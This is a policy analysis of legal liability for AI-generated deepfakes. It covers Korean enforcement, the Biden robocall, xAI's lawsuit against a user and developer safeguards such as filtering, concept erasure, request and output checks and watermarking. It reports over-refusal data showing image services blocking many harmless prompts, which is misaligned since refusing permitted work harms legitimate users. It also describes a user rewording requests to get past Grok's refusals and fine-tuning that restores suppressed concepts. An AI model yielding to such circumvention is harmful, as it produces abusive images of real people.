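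### South Korea's crackdown

South Korea offers a better test of deterrence because its police have pursued creators in large numbers. Enforcement was weaker in 2023, when the arrest rate for fake sexual material was 48 per cent and about half of those tried received suspended sentences, according to NPR's *South Korea investigates Telegram over alleged sexual deepfakes* (2024). Prosecutors also had to show that the creator meant to distribute the material. In October 2024 the country dropped that requirement and made it a crime even to possess or view sexual deepfakes.

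*Cheap AI tools fuel teen-driven rise in deepfake sex crimes* (Moon, 2025) reports that over the next year, Korean police identified 1,827 offences in a broad deepfake category and took action in 1,462 (80 per cent). The category includes blackmail and deception involving AI, so the rise from 48 per cent isn't a like-for-like comparison. Still, a creator whose case reached the police could no longer count on anonymity. He was unlikely to be held before trial, however, since police formally detained only 72 of the 1,438 people they arrested.

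South Korea's media regulator received 23,109 deepfake sex videos for review in 2024 and 15,808 in 2025, a drop of 32 per cent. But it received 17,378 in the first eight months of 2026, according to The Korea Herald's *No. of deepfake sex videos up for review exceeds last year's figure* (2026). At that rate, the year's total would be about 26,000, well above the 2024 peak.

This happened while the crackdown continued. *아동 성착취물 2000개가 PC 안에…경찰, 사이버성폭력 사범 3430명 무더기 검거* (김, 2026) reports that police caught 3,430 people for online sexual offences of all kinds in the crackdown's latest year, compared with 3,557 the year before. The regulator counts the videos people send it, not the videos people make, so better reporting could explain part of the increase. There might also have been even more fakes without the arrests. Even so, these figures give little sign that the threat of arrest keeps most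 would-be creators from acting.

South Korean investigators also depend on foreign messaging services and platforms. Police sent them 26,697 requests for data and received answers to about 58 per cent, according to The Korea Times' *As deepfake sex crimes surge, Korea's response struggles to keep pace* (2026). South Korea has not joined the Budapest Convention, a treaty that helps police cooperate on cybercrime, despite an invitation in 2023.

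### When the creator is a classmate

Teenagers made up 669 of the 963 suspects South Korea caught for sexual deepfakes between August 2024 and March 2025, and 72 of those teenagers were too young for criminal prosecution, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Police Arrest 963 for Deepfake Sexual Crimes*.

Police south of Seoul identified ten victims after eight boys made and shared sexual fakes of girls at their middle school. In July 2026, the police sent the four boys aged 14 or over to prosecutors and the four younger ones to a juvenile court, according to 서울신문's *같은 학교 여학생 사진으로 음란물 제작…중학생 8명 송치* (2026).

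School cases often don't have the problem Chesney and Citron describe, because the creator is easy to find at the victim's own school and is subject to the same country's laws. But he probably has no money to pay damages, and the law deliberately treats children more gently than adults. He may also not consider the penalty. Cho Seung-no, who leads a cybercrime team in the Seoul police, told a forum that many young suspects saw the fakes as entertainment to share with friends and said they hadn't realised they were committing a serious offence. A penalty can't deter someone who doesn't know about it, so speakers at the forum called for more education.

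Schools can also act without waiting for a verdict. After a high-school student allegedly made fakes of three classmates, a school violence committee ordered him to change schools while prosecutors still had the case (The Asia Business Daily, *Teenager Referred to Prosecutors for Producing and Distributing Deepfake Sexual Crime Content*, 2026). The transfer at least separates him from the victims, which a fine would not do, and his parents might pay the fine for him.

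Not all young creators are naive, however. Moon describes a 15-year-old who produced 590 pornographic deepfakes of celebrities and ran three Telegram channels with more than 800 users.

### The $150 Biden recording

Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received a call in a voice like President Joe Biden's, suggesting that they save their vote for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had paid a magician in New Orleans $150 to make the recording (Insurance Journal, 2025). Nothing that usually protects the creator of a fake applied to him, because he was an American adult, the authorities knew who he was, and he admitted what he had done.

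The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone companies, fined him $6 million. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, the agency held that he had initiated the calls, though he had not placed them himself, because he wrote the script, commissioned the voice, chose a false caller number and arranged the transmission. The fine was based on the false number. FCC (2024), which announced the proposed penalty, refers to "apparent spoofing violations", so playing the same recording from a genuine number would not have broken the spoofing rule.

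When the FCC made the fine final, its chair said, "We will find you, and you will pay," according to Bloomberg Law's *FCC Levies $6 Million Fine Against Biden Robocaller* (2024). In June 2025, however, a jury acquitted Kramer of 11 felony counts of voter suppression and 11 counts of impersonating a candidate, according to Connecticut Public (2025). He had argued that the voter suppression law did not apply because the primary was only a straw poll that the national Democratic Party had not approved.

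That November, after Kramer failed to appear in court, a federal judge ordered him to pay $7,500 to each of three voters who had sued and banned him from doing the same thing again nationwide. By December 2025 he was refusing to pay either the voters or the FCC.

The carrier did agree to pay. Kramer's calls passed through two other companies before reaching Lingo Telecom. Lingo gave them the highest level of caller ID attestation, a carrier's assurance that the number shown is genuine, which made other carriers less likely to flag them, according to Nextgov's *Mastermind behind Biden AI robocalls fined $6M by FCC* (2024). The FCC proposed a $2 million fine for inadequate customer checks, and Lingo settled for $1 million in August 2024. Lingo was much less to blame than Kramer, but it had a telephone business to protect and needed to stay on workable terms with its regulator. Kraakman's theory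 of gatekeepers relies on this difference between Lingo and Kramer.

### xAI sues a user

In July 2026 xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok, tried to make a creator pay by suing Terry Harwood, a South Carolina man whom police had arrested earlier that year on charges of sexually exploiting minors. xAI alleges that he opened several accounts under false identities and used Grok to turn ordinary photographs into sexual images, including child sexual abuse material. The company says that Grok refused some of his requests and that he kept rewording them to get past its safeguards. According to The Next Web's *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (2026), xAI was itself a defendant at the time, in cases that blame the company for what Grok produces.

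xAI wants damages, a permanent ban on Harwood's use of Grok and a declaration that he broke its terms of service, according to Quartz (2026). Any damages would go to xAI, which says he exposed it to legal risk and harmed its reputation. The people in the photographs would still have to bring their own claims.

xAI also said in the complaint that, up to that point in 2026, it had suspended 52,222 accounts and sent 73,604 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for reports of child sexual abuse material. It said these actions had contributed to at least 244 arrests. That is about one arrest for every 300 reports, though this ratio doesn't measure the share of offenders arrested or convicted, because one person can generate many reports, some users live abroad and investigations take months. xAI has an interest in showing that it catches offenders,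 but its figures still suggest that most reports had not yet led to an arrest.

A hosted model can at least make the creator easier to find. In a letter to Senator Chuck Grassley, xAI said that its reports include names, email addresses, internet addresses, session data and, where available, phone numbers. It keeps the data for 12 months. The developer of an open-weight model has no such record. Even with a hosted model, the authorities depend on what the operator passes on. According to Michigan Public (2026), new plaintiffs in a class action against xAI allege that it shared too little information about one suspected creator.

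### The case for leaving toolmakers alone

Some policy analysts think liability should stay with creators despite these gaps. Ball's *The Deepfake Challenge*, written for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, contrasts two kinds of law. One requires developers, social networks and similar companies to prevent deceptive AI content from spreading. The other makes users liable after they spread harmful fakes, such as non-consensual sexual images.

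Ball prefers laws against harmful conduct to laws that require companies to stop deceptive content in advance. Stopping it in advance may not be technically possible, he argues, and a law that requires the impossible burdens companies while giving people a false sense of safety. He thinks a law against harmful conduct is easier to enforce, because it deals with harm that someone has already demonstrated, and less likely to lock in today's technology. He doesn't claim that any law will solve the problem, and he thinks that trying to eliminate deceptive content altogether would do more harm than good.

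The argument about cost is good, since punishing a creator does not block anyone's lawful pictures. The claim about enforcement is much weaker. Harm is easier to prove after it has happened, but Kramer's case shows that proving it may achieve little even when the creator admits what he did.

Ball also combines two separate questions, whether the law should act before or after harm and whom it should hold responsible. A court can hold a developer liable after a fake has hurt someone, even if no regulator told the company in advance which filter to build. So his objection to impossible technical mandates counts against some duties on toolmakers, but not against all liability for them. Even a policy of pursuing only creators would need companies to keep records and answer police requests, as Korea's unanswered requests show.

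### How much deterrence is left to find

Creator liability probably deters adults who have something to lose and expect their victims to recognise them. It also stops some prolific offenders by imprisoning them, and Strahler's case suggests that for a few people nothing milder will work. It does much less to stop strangers using untraceable accounts, fraudsters in uncooperative countries and children who don't know they are committing a crime. A conviction also doesn't necessarily compensate anyone, since a man serving 15 years is unlikely to earn enough to pay damages.

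Many cases never reach the police. Fewer than 1 per cent of the abuse cases in UNICEF's wider survey reached any official service. If victims reported sexual fakes as rarely, a police force that caught 80 per cent of the creators reported to it would still catch fewer than one in 100 of all creators.

In the earlier worked example, the developer's filter pays for itself as long as at least 167 of the 1,000 incidents would otherwise occur. If each precaution were used alone, creator liability would therefore have to deter about 83 per cent of incidents before the filter became a waste of money, and about 73 per cent before platform screening did. South Korea's 32 per cent fall in reported videos is far below both figures, even if the crackdown caused all of it, and the fall lasted only a year.

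## What model developers can prevent, and at what cost

The worked example assumed that a developer's filter stops 60 per cent of the incidents it reaches. In practice, developers can choose from several precautions, from changes to the training data to a hidden watermark in the finished image. Their effectiveness ranges from blocking nearly every sexual image they are applied to, to preventing no fakes. Most of the figures come from companies testing their own products or from researchers working with older open-weight models, and few measure likeness misuse directly.

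### Removing images from the training data

If the developer removes sexual images from the training data, the model should be bad at drawing naked bodies, whatever face a user supplies later.

Three Stability AI releases offer a rough test of removing sexual images from training data. The company trained Stable Diffusion 1, released in August 2022, on lightly filtered web data that included a good deal of pornography. For version 2, released that November, it removed adult images with an automatic filter, and users complained. It seems to have used sexual training images again for SDXL, released in July 2023. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper et al., 2025) reports that Civitai hosted 37,075 modified versions of Stable Diffusion 1 with a sexual tag, 186 of version 2 and 19,015 of SDXL.

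The drop to 186 exaggerates the filter's effect, because people were avoiding version 2 for every purpose. For every non-sexual modified model, there were 0.49 sexual ones based on version 1 and 0.20 based on version 2. Those ratios imply about 75,000 non-sexual models based on version 1 and only about 900 based on version 2. Reddit users complained that version 2 also handled celebrities and artists poorly. The ratio of sexual to non-sexual models, which allows for this general unpopularity, fell by about 60 per cent. Even that doesn't show that people made fewer sexual images, because anyone who disliked version 2 could keep using version 1.

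Filtering can also fail. Alibaba reported in a single sentence that it had filtered sexual images from the training data for Wan 2.1, an open-weight video model. Yet when Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai and an archive of it for video models, Wan models made up 62 per cent of the sexual results.

One difficulty is finding the images to remove. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues tested more than 20 automatic ways of detecting children in training data (*Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, 2025). They chose children because a model trained on images of children and on adult sexual content can combine the two into abusive images, even if its training data contained none. Child-safety organisations therefore recommend keeping images of children out of any dataset that contains adult sexual content, and OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to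 follow their recommendations.

The best detector found 94 per cent of the pictures containing children. It also flagged 35 per cent of the pictures without children, and these made up nearly two-thirds of what it removed. In a dataset of billions, the 6 per cent of pictures containing children that it missed would come to millions.

Creţu and colleagues took nine days to sort 34 million images on eight high-end processors. At that speed, sorting about two billion images would take one processor around ten years, or 100 processors about five weeks. That is in the same range as the tens of thousands of processor-hours they report for training Stable Diffusion 1.

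They then trained models on the filtered data and tried to make them draw a child wearing glasses, a legal stand-in for abusive images. They needed at most 12 attempts to get one with high probability, although the children looked at least six years older than those from unfiltered models. The filtered models also had trouble drawing playgrounds, and drew fewer young women when asked for a "woman" or a "mother". An earlier team had removed every picture of a person, and its model couldn't draw people at all, so few customers would want it.

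Removing pictures of identifiable people from the training data has a narrower effect. It may stop a model from drawing a singer by name, but for most people there is little or nothing to remove. Creţu and colleagues confirmed this with three child actors who became famous only after the training data was collected. Their models could not draw any of them by name. An ordinary person is at risk from a photograph that somebody supplies later, and cleaning the data beforehand does not remove that risk.

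### Suppressing a concept in the trained model

Retraining a large model from scratch is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to remove a concept from a model that is already trained. An image model starts from random noise and turns it into a picture step by step. In one common method, researchers compare the steps the model takes with and without an unwanted word in the prompt to find how the word changes them. They then train the model to change its steps in the opposite direction whenever the word appears.

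Training a model to suppress nudity works fairly well at first. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) reports a test of Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 200 prompts and 20 images for each. The original model produced nudity in 2,700 of the 4,000 images. Two standard suppression methods cut that to 212 and 686. The best of the paper's own variants cut it to 18, but the same nudity detector guided the training and counted the results, which makes that number look better than it is.

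A model can regain a suppressed concept without anyone trying to restore it. In *Erased but Recoverable*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) suppressed Stable Diffusion's ability to generate guns, then fine-tuned the resulting models on four photographs of a dog. With one standard suppression method, the success rate for prompts asking for a gun rose from 2 to 24 per cent, and the rate for adversarial prompts rose from 20 to 51 per cent. With their own method, which leaves alone the parts of the model that later training tends to preserve, the rates rose only from 0 to 6 per cent and from 10 to 16 per cent. They say that neither their method nor any similar one can guarantee protection against someone who deliberately teaches the model the concept again.

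*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that erasing a concept can also damage neighbouring ones, and that some models still drew couch-like and bear-like objects after researchers had erased "couch" and "teddy bear". Those tests cover everyday objects, not faces. To suppress a person's likeness, a developer has to know who she is. A developer could suppress the likenesses of a few thousand celebrities, but not that of a user's former colleague whose face the model never learned.

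### Checking requests

The operator of a hosted model can screen a request before using any computing power on the picture. Early checks looked for forbidden words, while newer ones use a language model to judge what the user is asking for.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports a test in which the company wrote prompts designed to break its rules and recorded what its checks would have caught, without letting them block anything. Of 3,112 images, 685 broke the rules, and the request check would have stopped 77.2 per cent of those. When the model reasoned before drawing, the same check would have stopped only 47.8 per cent of the violating images. In that mode, the model had already turned most of the bad requests into harmless pictures, and the remaining violations came from requests that were harder to spot.

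Checks like these also block harmless requests. In *OVERT*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) sent five image services harmless prompts that sounded risky, and harmful versions of those prompts. The table shows the percentage of prompts each service refused in the two categories closest to likeness misuse.

| Service | Sexual topics, harmless | Sexual topics, harmful | Private individuals, harmless | Private individuals, harmful |
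|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen 3 | 68.0 | 100.0 | 36.0 | 58.5 |
| DALL-E 3, through its programming interface | 34.0 | 98.5 | 7.5 | 55.0 |
| DALL-E 3, through ChatGPT | 36.5 | 100.0 | 88.0 | 93.0 |
| Flux 1.1 Pro | 62.0 | 99.5 | 14.5 | 10.0 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 7.5 | 16.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

All these models are now old, and Cheng and colleagues chose prompts likely to trigger refusals, so ordinary users would have seen far fewer refusals. The pattern is still informative. Four of the five services refused almost every harmful sexual request. They did much worse on requests for sensitive information about individuals, and Flux refused more of the harmless requests of this kind than the harmful ones. Flux relied on checking the finished image for explicit content, and images that breach someone's privacy often contain none.

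Across all categories and services, safer results correlated with more refusals of harmless prompts (rank correlation 0.898, where 1 is perfect). Much of this appears to be a matter of policy, since the two versions of DALL-E 3 used the same model, but one refused 7.5 per cent of harmless requests about individuals and the other refused 88 per cent.

### Matching faces against consent records

A hosted service that accepts photographs can compare the face in an upload with faces it has on file. Software turns each face into a list of numbers and measures how close two lists are. The service can keep a file of people who need protection and refuse uploads that match it, or keep a file of people who have agreed to appear and accept only uploads that match it.

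Famous people are easy to protect with the first kind of file. The developer can look for their names in requests and can find many photographs to compare with an upload. In 2022 this would have addressed much of the problem, because early users of Stable Diffusion mostly made sexual fakes of celebrities. According to Kamachee and colleagues, that changed when new fine-tuning tools made it easy to target private individuals.

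A filter wouldn't flag the former colleague's name, and the service has no picture of her, so the software can't distinguish her face in an upload from the user's own face or his sister's. To protect her with a list, the developer would have to collect images of her face before anybody misused it, and she would have to trust the developer with that data.

According to OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), the company did not let users generate public figures from text when it launched its video generator Sora 2. It blocked videos of real people, except users who had agreed through a feature called cameo, and restricted uploads of pictures of realistic people. The upload restriction protects unknown people as well as famous ones, but it stops a user from animating a picture of his late grandfather.

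In the card, OpenAI gave no error rate for the cameo check. A match shows that someone agreed to appear, but not that she agreed to a particular video, so the company also checked any video of a real person for nudity and some kinds of fraud.

### Checking the finished picture

The operator can also check an image after the model generates it and before the user sees it. In OpenAI's test of Images 2.0, this check alone caught 87.3 per cent of the violating images. Together with the request check, it caught 96.1 per cent, so 27 violating images got through out of 3,112 images in total. In the reasoning mode, the two checks together caught only 87.5 per cent, but the model produced proportionally fewer violating images, so about the same share of the total got through (58 of 6,944).

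OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* gives results by subject for two newer models. With prompts meant to produce sexual images, 0.52 per cent of attempts on one model and 1.04 per cent on the other ended with an unsafe picture reaching the user, compared with 2.07 per cent for Images 2.0. A mixed category that includes compromising pictures of real people came out at 1.64 and 1.53 per cent. The improvements are too small to be statistically significant. (OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page already lists a card for version 2.6.)

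A failure rate of 1.04 per cent is low for a single attempt, but someone who made 100 attempts would have about a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts were independent. The man xAI sued allegedly kept rewording his requests to try again. Closing accounts after repeated violations therefore matters nearly as much as the filter.

In OpenAI's tests of Sora 2, the checks blocked 98.4 per cent of sexual content that used a likeness and let through 97.6 per cent of harmless content. Suppose that one request in 1,000 is abusive (an invented figure). In a million requests, the checks would stop 984 abusive videos and about 24,000 harmless ones, or about 24 harmless videos for each abusive one. The true ratio is probably much lower, because OpenAI tested with difficult prompts and most people's requests are clearly harmless. Still, when abuse is rare, a small error rate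 affects many more legitimate users than abusers.

Blocking a finished picture also wastes the computing used to make it, and a second model has to inspect every picture, including those that pass. The system cards don't report how much this costs or how much delay it adds.

### Marking pictures so that others can trace them

Once a picture has left the service, a developer can only hope that people will recognise where it came from. The developer can help them by attaching a record of the picture's origin to the file, using an industry standard called C2PA, or by putting an invisible watermark in the picture itself.

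*SynthID-Image* (2025) describes how Google watermarks AI-generated images. One neural network makes tiny changes to the pixels of a finished picture, and a second network detects them later. Google trains the networks to work even after someone resizes, crops or compresses the picture. The mark can also carry a short message, which can be used to distinguish pictures from different sources.

A stronger mark survives more editing and can carry a longer message, but it is easier to see. The engineers compared marked and unmarked pictures side by side, aiming for marks so faint that they could pick out the marked picture little better than by chance. They had the most trouble with logos and black-and-white pictures. Marking takes some extra computing, and for still images it can't start until the picture is finished. Protection against a determined attacker remains, in the paper's words, "largely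 unsolved".

OpenAI now marks ChatGPT Images output with both C2PA and SynthID. The European Union's AI Act has required marking since 2 August 2026, though systems already on the market had until 2 December, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC, explains in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) that companies can follow a voluntary code of practice on how to comply.

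Marking generated content can help against deception if somebody checks for the marks. It does little for the victim of a sexual fake, who is harmed even if nobody is deceived. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues value traceability because they want developers to make it hard to create such images anonymously. A mark that led back to an account would serve that purpose.

### What is left after a download

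The operator of a hosted model can change any of these checks overnight. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL-E 2 as a hosted model in April 2022, with filtered training data, blocked celebrity names and checks on requests and outputs. Researchers later got some sexual images out of it, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used it to make sexual fakes of particular people on a large scale. Stable Diffusion, released with open weights four months after DALL-E 2, became one of the main tools for making such fakes. But a company that hosts its model must still choose to act. Grok, also a hosted model, was producing thousands of sexualised images an hour in late December 2025.

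Users of an open-weight model can skip the checks on requests, faces and finished pictures, as well as a watermark like Google's. The download includes only the safeguards built into the model itself, which are data filtering and suppression. The developer can't strengthen either in copies that people already have.

In language models, filtering is much more durable than suppression. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats from the training data of several models, using less than 1 per cent of the computing that training required. When they then trained the models on the missing material, the filtered models resisted learning it for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added afterwards. Filtering did not reduce the models' other abilities. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data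 Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) also describes strict filtering as the hardest safeguard to undo so far, but calls protecting open-weight models an unsolved problem.

The evidence from image models is less encouraging. Creţu and colleagues found that brief fine-tuning removed whatever protection their filter had given, and that fine-tuning could work even against a perfect filter. One likely reason for the difference is that expert biology consists of many separate facts, while a model that can already draw adults needs to learn little more to draw a child. The same may be true of naked bodies. O'Brien and colleagues also found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information if the user included it in the prompt, much as someone making a sexual fake supplies the victim's photograph.

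Suppression may yet become more effective. Kamachee and colleagues point to a newer method that withstood 2,500 steps of training on sexual images. Developers can also offer a model as a hosted service first, see how people misuse it, and fix what they can before releasing the weights.

Few developers of open-weight models report doing any of this. Kamachee and colleagues looked at ten popular open-weight video generators. None of the developers reported suppressing sexual content, releasing the model in stages, or testing whether fine-tuning would bring sexual content back. Five of the generators had licences that prohibit non-consensual intimate images. Such a ban costs almost nothing to write, but nobody can enforce it on a stranger's computer. The researchers wrote to all ten developers and received one brief reply.

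Kamachee and colleagues argue that releasing one more unsafe model makes a difference even when others are already in circulation, because extra effort and inconvenience put some people off even if others get through. But users ignored the safer Stable Diffusion 2 because an older model did the job just as well. That is less likely to happen when a new model can do something older ones can't, such as generate realistic video, so the developer's choices before release matter more in those cases.

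These figures change the worked example, which assumed that a hosted operator's checks stopped 60 per cent of the incidents they reached. On that assumption, the developer was the cheapest cost avoider if its checks reached at least 53 per cent of all incidents. If the checks stopped 96 per cent of the incidents they reached, that threshold would fall to a third. However, if half of the people refused then succeeded with another tool, it would be two-thirds.

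### Does the developer need to know about consent?

Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues propose making developers responsible. The obvious objection is that a developer can't tell whether the person in a photograph consented or what the user plans to do with the output.

The objection is weak for sexual images, because a hosted service that refuses to undress anyone doesn't have to find out whether the person shown consented. It will turn away some artists and some adults who want such pictures of themselves, but it needs no list of faces and protects unknown people as well as famous ones. The measurements also suggest that sexual content is among the easiest for a filter to recognise.

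The objection is much stronger for fraud and unlicensed replicas. OpenAI describes unauthorised use of a likeness as "highly context dependent", and says that classifiers can't easily detect some deceptive content. A video of a man recommending an investment contains nothing forbidden, and it looks the same whether he was paid for it or has never heard of it. For staff training, a company might order a recording in which its chief executive asks for an urgent transfer, and a thief might play an identical recording to the accounts department over the telephone. The developer can't distinguish these cases by examining the content, but it can ask for proof of consent, as some voice-cloning firms do, or refuse to depict real people at all.

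## Product liability for image, video and voice generators

A person injured by a defective product can usually sue the manufacturer, even if she never bought the product and can't prove that anyone was careless. American courts developed these claims in the 1960s and 1970s, and they can extend them to new products without waiting for a legislature. That makes product liability an attractive way to make developers pay for likeness misuse, but courts built the doctrine around machines that cause physical injury, and it is harder to apply to software that generates images.

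### Three kinds of defect

A manufacturing defect affects particular units, such as one car that left the factory with a loose brake line. The manufacturer is liable even if it inspected the car carefully. An image generator might have this kind of defect if a faulty update switched off the filter on some of its servers.

A product can also be defective because it lacks an adequate warning, but warnings would do little to prevent likeness misuse. A man who uploads a former colleague's photograph to generate a nude image of her already knows what the software will do, and she never sees the warning.

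Most claims against developers have to allege a design defect, a flaw in a product's plan that makes every unit unreasonably dangerous. Courts often apply a risk-utility test, under which a design is defective if a safer one was feasible and worth its cost. Some ask instead whether the product was as safe as an ordinary user would expect.

Let *c* be the extra cost of the safer design, including any usefulness it gives up. Let *H*₀ and *H*₁ be the expected harm from the existing and safer designs, respectively. The existing design is defective if *c* < *H*₀ − *H*₁. In the original worked example, the developer's filter cost $5 million a year and cut harm from $50 million to $20 million, so a generator without it would be defective.

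This is Learned Hand's comparison applied to a design. A company that adopts the filter owes nothing for the $20 million of harm that still occurs, even though lawyers call product liability strict. It therefore has little reason to limit how many people use the product. Shavell criticized negligence for the same reason.

The test also applies to one product at a time, so a court could find an unfiltered generator defective without considering whether a platform could have prevented more misuse.

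### The proposal to sue developers

Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues want American courts to hold the companies that develop and deploy generators liable for design defects. They rule out users as too numerous, anonymous and poor to sue, and platforms as protected by Section 230, which they don't expect Congress to repeal. They also think regulators are too slow, and point out that Americans were building petrol cars by 1893 but no state law requiring seat belts took effect until 1984.

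Developers, by contrast, profit from the tools, know about the harm and can change the design. On this proposal, a generator is defective if someone can use it to make sexual images of a real person instantly, anonymously and untraceably. A safe design has two main features:

- **Traceability.** The file carries a watermark that leads back to whoever made it. The developer could record internet addresses, require accounts or even ask for government identification. Synthesia, a company that makes videos with AI presenters, already watermarks its videos and keeps a record of each one.
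- **No identifiable people in sexual images.** Users could make sexual images from written descriptions, but could not upload a photograph or video as the starting point.

A company that adopted these safeguards would not be liable even if a fake still hurt someone, but one that didn't could have to compensate the victim or surrender its profits. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues rely on "friction", meaning small obstacles that put off people who make fakes casually, and don't expect to stop determined users. They offer the scheme as a stopgap until legislation arrives.

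Recent events have weakened the argument that product liability can respond faster than legislation. In 2025, Congress made it a crime to publish sexual deepfakes. Minnesota's ban on nudification tools was due to take effect less than three months after its enactment, according to the state Attorney General's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026). The best-known product liability case against an AI company lasted 15 months and ended without a trial.

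### Is a generator a product?

The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, defines a product as tangible personal property that someone distributes commercially. Courts can also include other things, such as electricity, that people distribute and use in a similar way. Software is a borderline case. Courts have generally refused to treat words, ideas and images as products. For example, they rejected product liability claims over a video game that allegedly inspired a stabbing and over Dungeons & Dragons books.

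*Garcia v. Character Technologies* suggests a way round this. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in 2024 after long conversations with chatbots that play fictional characters on the app Character.AI. She sued over what the chatbots said and also over the app's design, including its failure to check users' ages and the characters' human mannerisms.

On 20 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court in central Florida, refused to dismiss most of Garcia's claims. She held that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app itself and not from ideas or expressions within it. She drew on a 2022 Florida decision in which the court let a man hit by a Lyft driver sue over the design of Lyft's app because he blamed it for distracting the driver.

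A woman could use the same distinction to complain that a generator accepts photographs of strangers and makes nude images of them. The developer would reply that the harm came from the image, which is expression. Conway faced much the same argument about the chatbots' words, which had allegedly harmed Sewell. She answered that those conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects.

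Other courts have also considered features separately. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2024), a federal judge in the American litigation over social media addiction rejected the companies' "all or nothing" argument that their platforms were not products. Some design claims went ahead, but Section 230 or the First Amendment barred others.

Judge Conway allowed Character Technologies to rely on its users' right to receive speech, but was "not prepared" at that stage to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. The developer of an image generator may have a stronger argument that its output is speech, because courts have long treated films and pictures as expression. That argument would not necessarily protect a tool that digitally undresses real people, since several state supreme courts have upheld laws against sharing intimate photographs without consent.

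*Garcia* is a weak precedent. Conway applied Florida law and assumed that Garcia's allegations were true, and her ruling does not bind other courts. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026 and the court dismissed the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026), so no jury tested the allegations and no appeal court reviewed the ruling. The law professor Eric Goldman thought early victories like this might give plaintiffs "false hope" (Goldman, *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*).

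### Was there a safer design?

A plaintiff suing over sexual images made with a hosted model can point to safeguards that other companies already use, such as screening requests and finished images. She only has to show that these safeguards are worth their cost, even if they don't catch everything.

The design that Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues recommend has gaps. Banning uploads protects the former colleague, whose face the model has never learned, but not a singer whom the model can draw from her name alone, so the developer would also need to block names. A user could also make a fictional nude from text with one company's generator, then add a real face with another company's face-swap tool. The second company would then have to recognise that the result was sexual.

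They would limit tracing to pictures of real people, so that people who make other kinds of pictures stay anonymous. But software can't easily tell whether a realistic face belongs to a real person, so a cautious developer would probably trace every picture with a face in it, including those made by people with good reasons to stay anonymous.

Neither feature would do much to prevent voice fraud, so someone suing over a cloned voice would have to propose a different design, such as one that requires proof of the speaker's consent.

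### People who never used the product

The person shown in a fake is usually a bystander, with no contract or other connection to the developer. Courts once limited many product claims to buyers, but most now let foreseeable bystanders sue. Florida's supreme court did so in *West v. Caterpillar Tractor* (1976), a case about a woman struck by a reversing road grader. The court found that every other state to consider the question had also allowed bystanders to sue.

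Developers of image generators can no longer plausibly call sexual deepfakes unforeseeable, but foreseeability may not be enough to make them liable. In *Garcia*, Judge Conway noted that Florida law also requires the defendant to be in a position to control the risk. The operator of a hosted model can control it, but the developer of an open-weight model mostly can't after release.

Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues suggest that a court could extend the duty to users, including children who get into serious trouble for making fakes with an unsafe tool. That would let a schoolboy sue the developer over the consequences he faced for abusing his classmate. This liability might give the developer another reason to keep children out, but a jury would probably have little sympathy for him.

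They accept that political fakes are different. Damage to democracy has no particular victim who could sue, and the First Amendment gives political speech its strongest protection. They hope that safeguards against sexual images will reduce political fakes too, but blocking nudity would not prevent fakes that show politicians clothed.

### When the user means to do harm

A developer will say that the user caused the harm, not the company. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues answer that a person who leaves a loaded gun in a playground is liable if a child fires it. The comparison is most convincing for young users, because an adult who deliberately uses a generator to abuse a former coworker is much more responsible for his actions than a child with a gun.

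Under American tort law, someone else's deliberate wrong doesn't excuse a defendant if the danger of that wrong is what made the defendant's conduct careless. For example, a landlord who leaves the front door of an apartment building broken may still be liable if a burglar gets in.

Gun cases show how reluctant courts can be to apply this principle to manufacturers. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), New York's highest court held that gun makers owed no duty to people shot with illegally obtained handguns, because distributors, dealers and criminals made the link between the makers and the shootings too remote. In 2005 Congress blocked most lawsuits against gun makers over criminal use. The statute allows some claims about defective designs, but treats a shooter's deliberate crime as the sole legal cause of the injury.

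Cases about vehicles are more favourable to plaintiffs. In *Larsen v. General Motors* (1968), a federal appeals court held that a car maker had to design for collisions even though crashing is not a car's intended use. Lawsuits against Hyundai and Kia involved deliberate crime. The companies had sold millions of cars without immobilisers, the devices that stop thieves from starting an engine without the right key, and videos explaining how to steal the cars spread online. In November 2023, a federal judge in California let a group of cities pursue claims against both companies, even though other people had committed the thefts.

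A plaintiff has a better argument against the operator of a hosted generator than against a gun or car maker. The maker loses control of the product when it sells it, whereas the operator receives the photograph and the instruction and makes the fake itself. The developer of an open-weight model is much more like the gun makers in *Hamilton*, since other people may fine-tune, host and run the model before anyone gets hurt.

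Courts also rarely excuse a defendant because the wrongdoer, like James Strahler, would probably have found another tool. A developer could therefore have to pay for harm even if its safeguards would only have sent the user to a competitor, and total misuse might hardly change.

### Humiliation, money and profits

Courts that apply product liability usually compensate emotional harm only when it follows a physical injury. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues say this rule exists to stop an unlimited number of upset people from suing. A sexual fake doesn't create that problem, because only the person it shows would have a claim. That is a good reason to change the rule, but a trial judge might well leave that to an appeal court or legislature.

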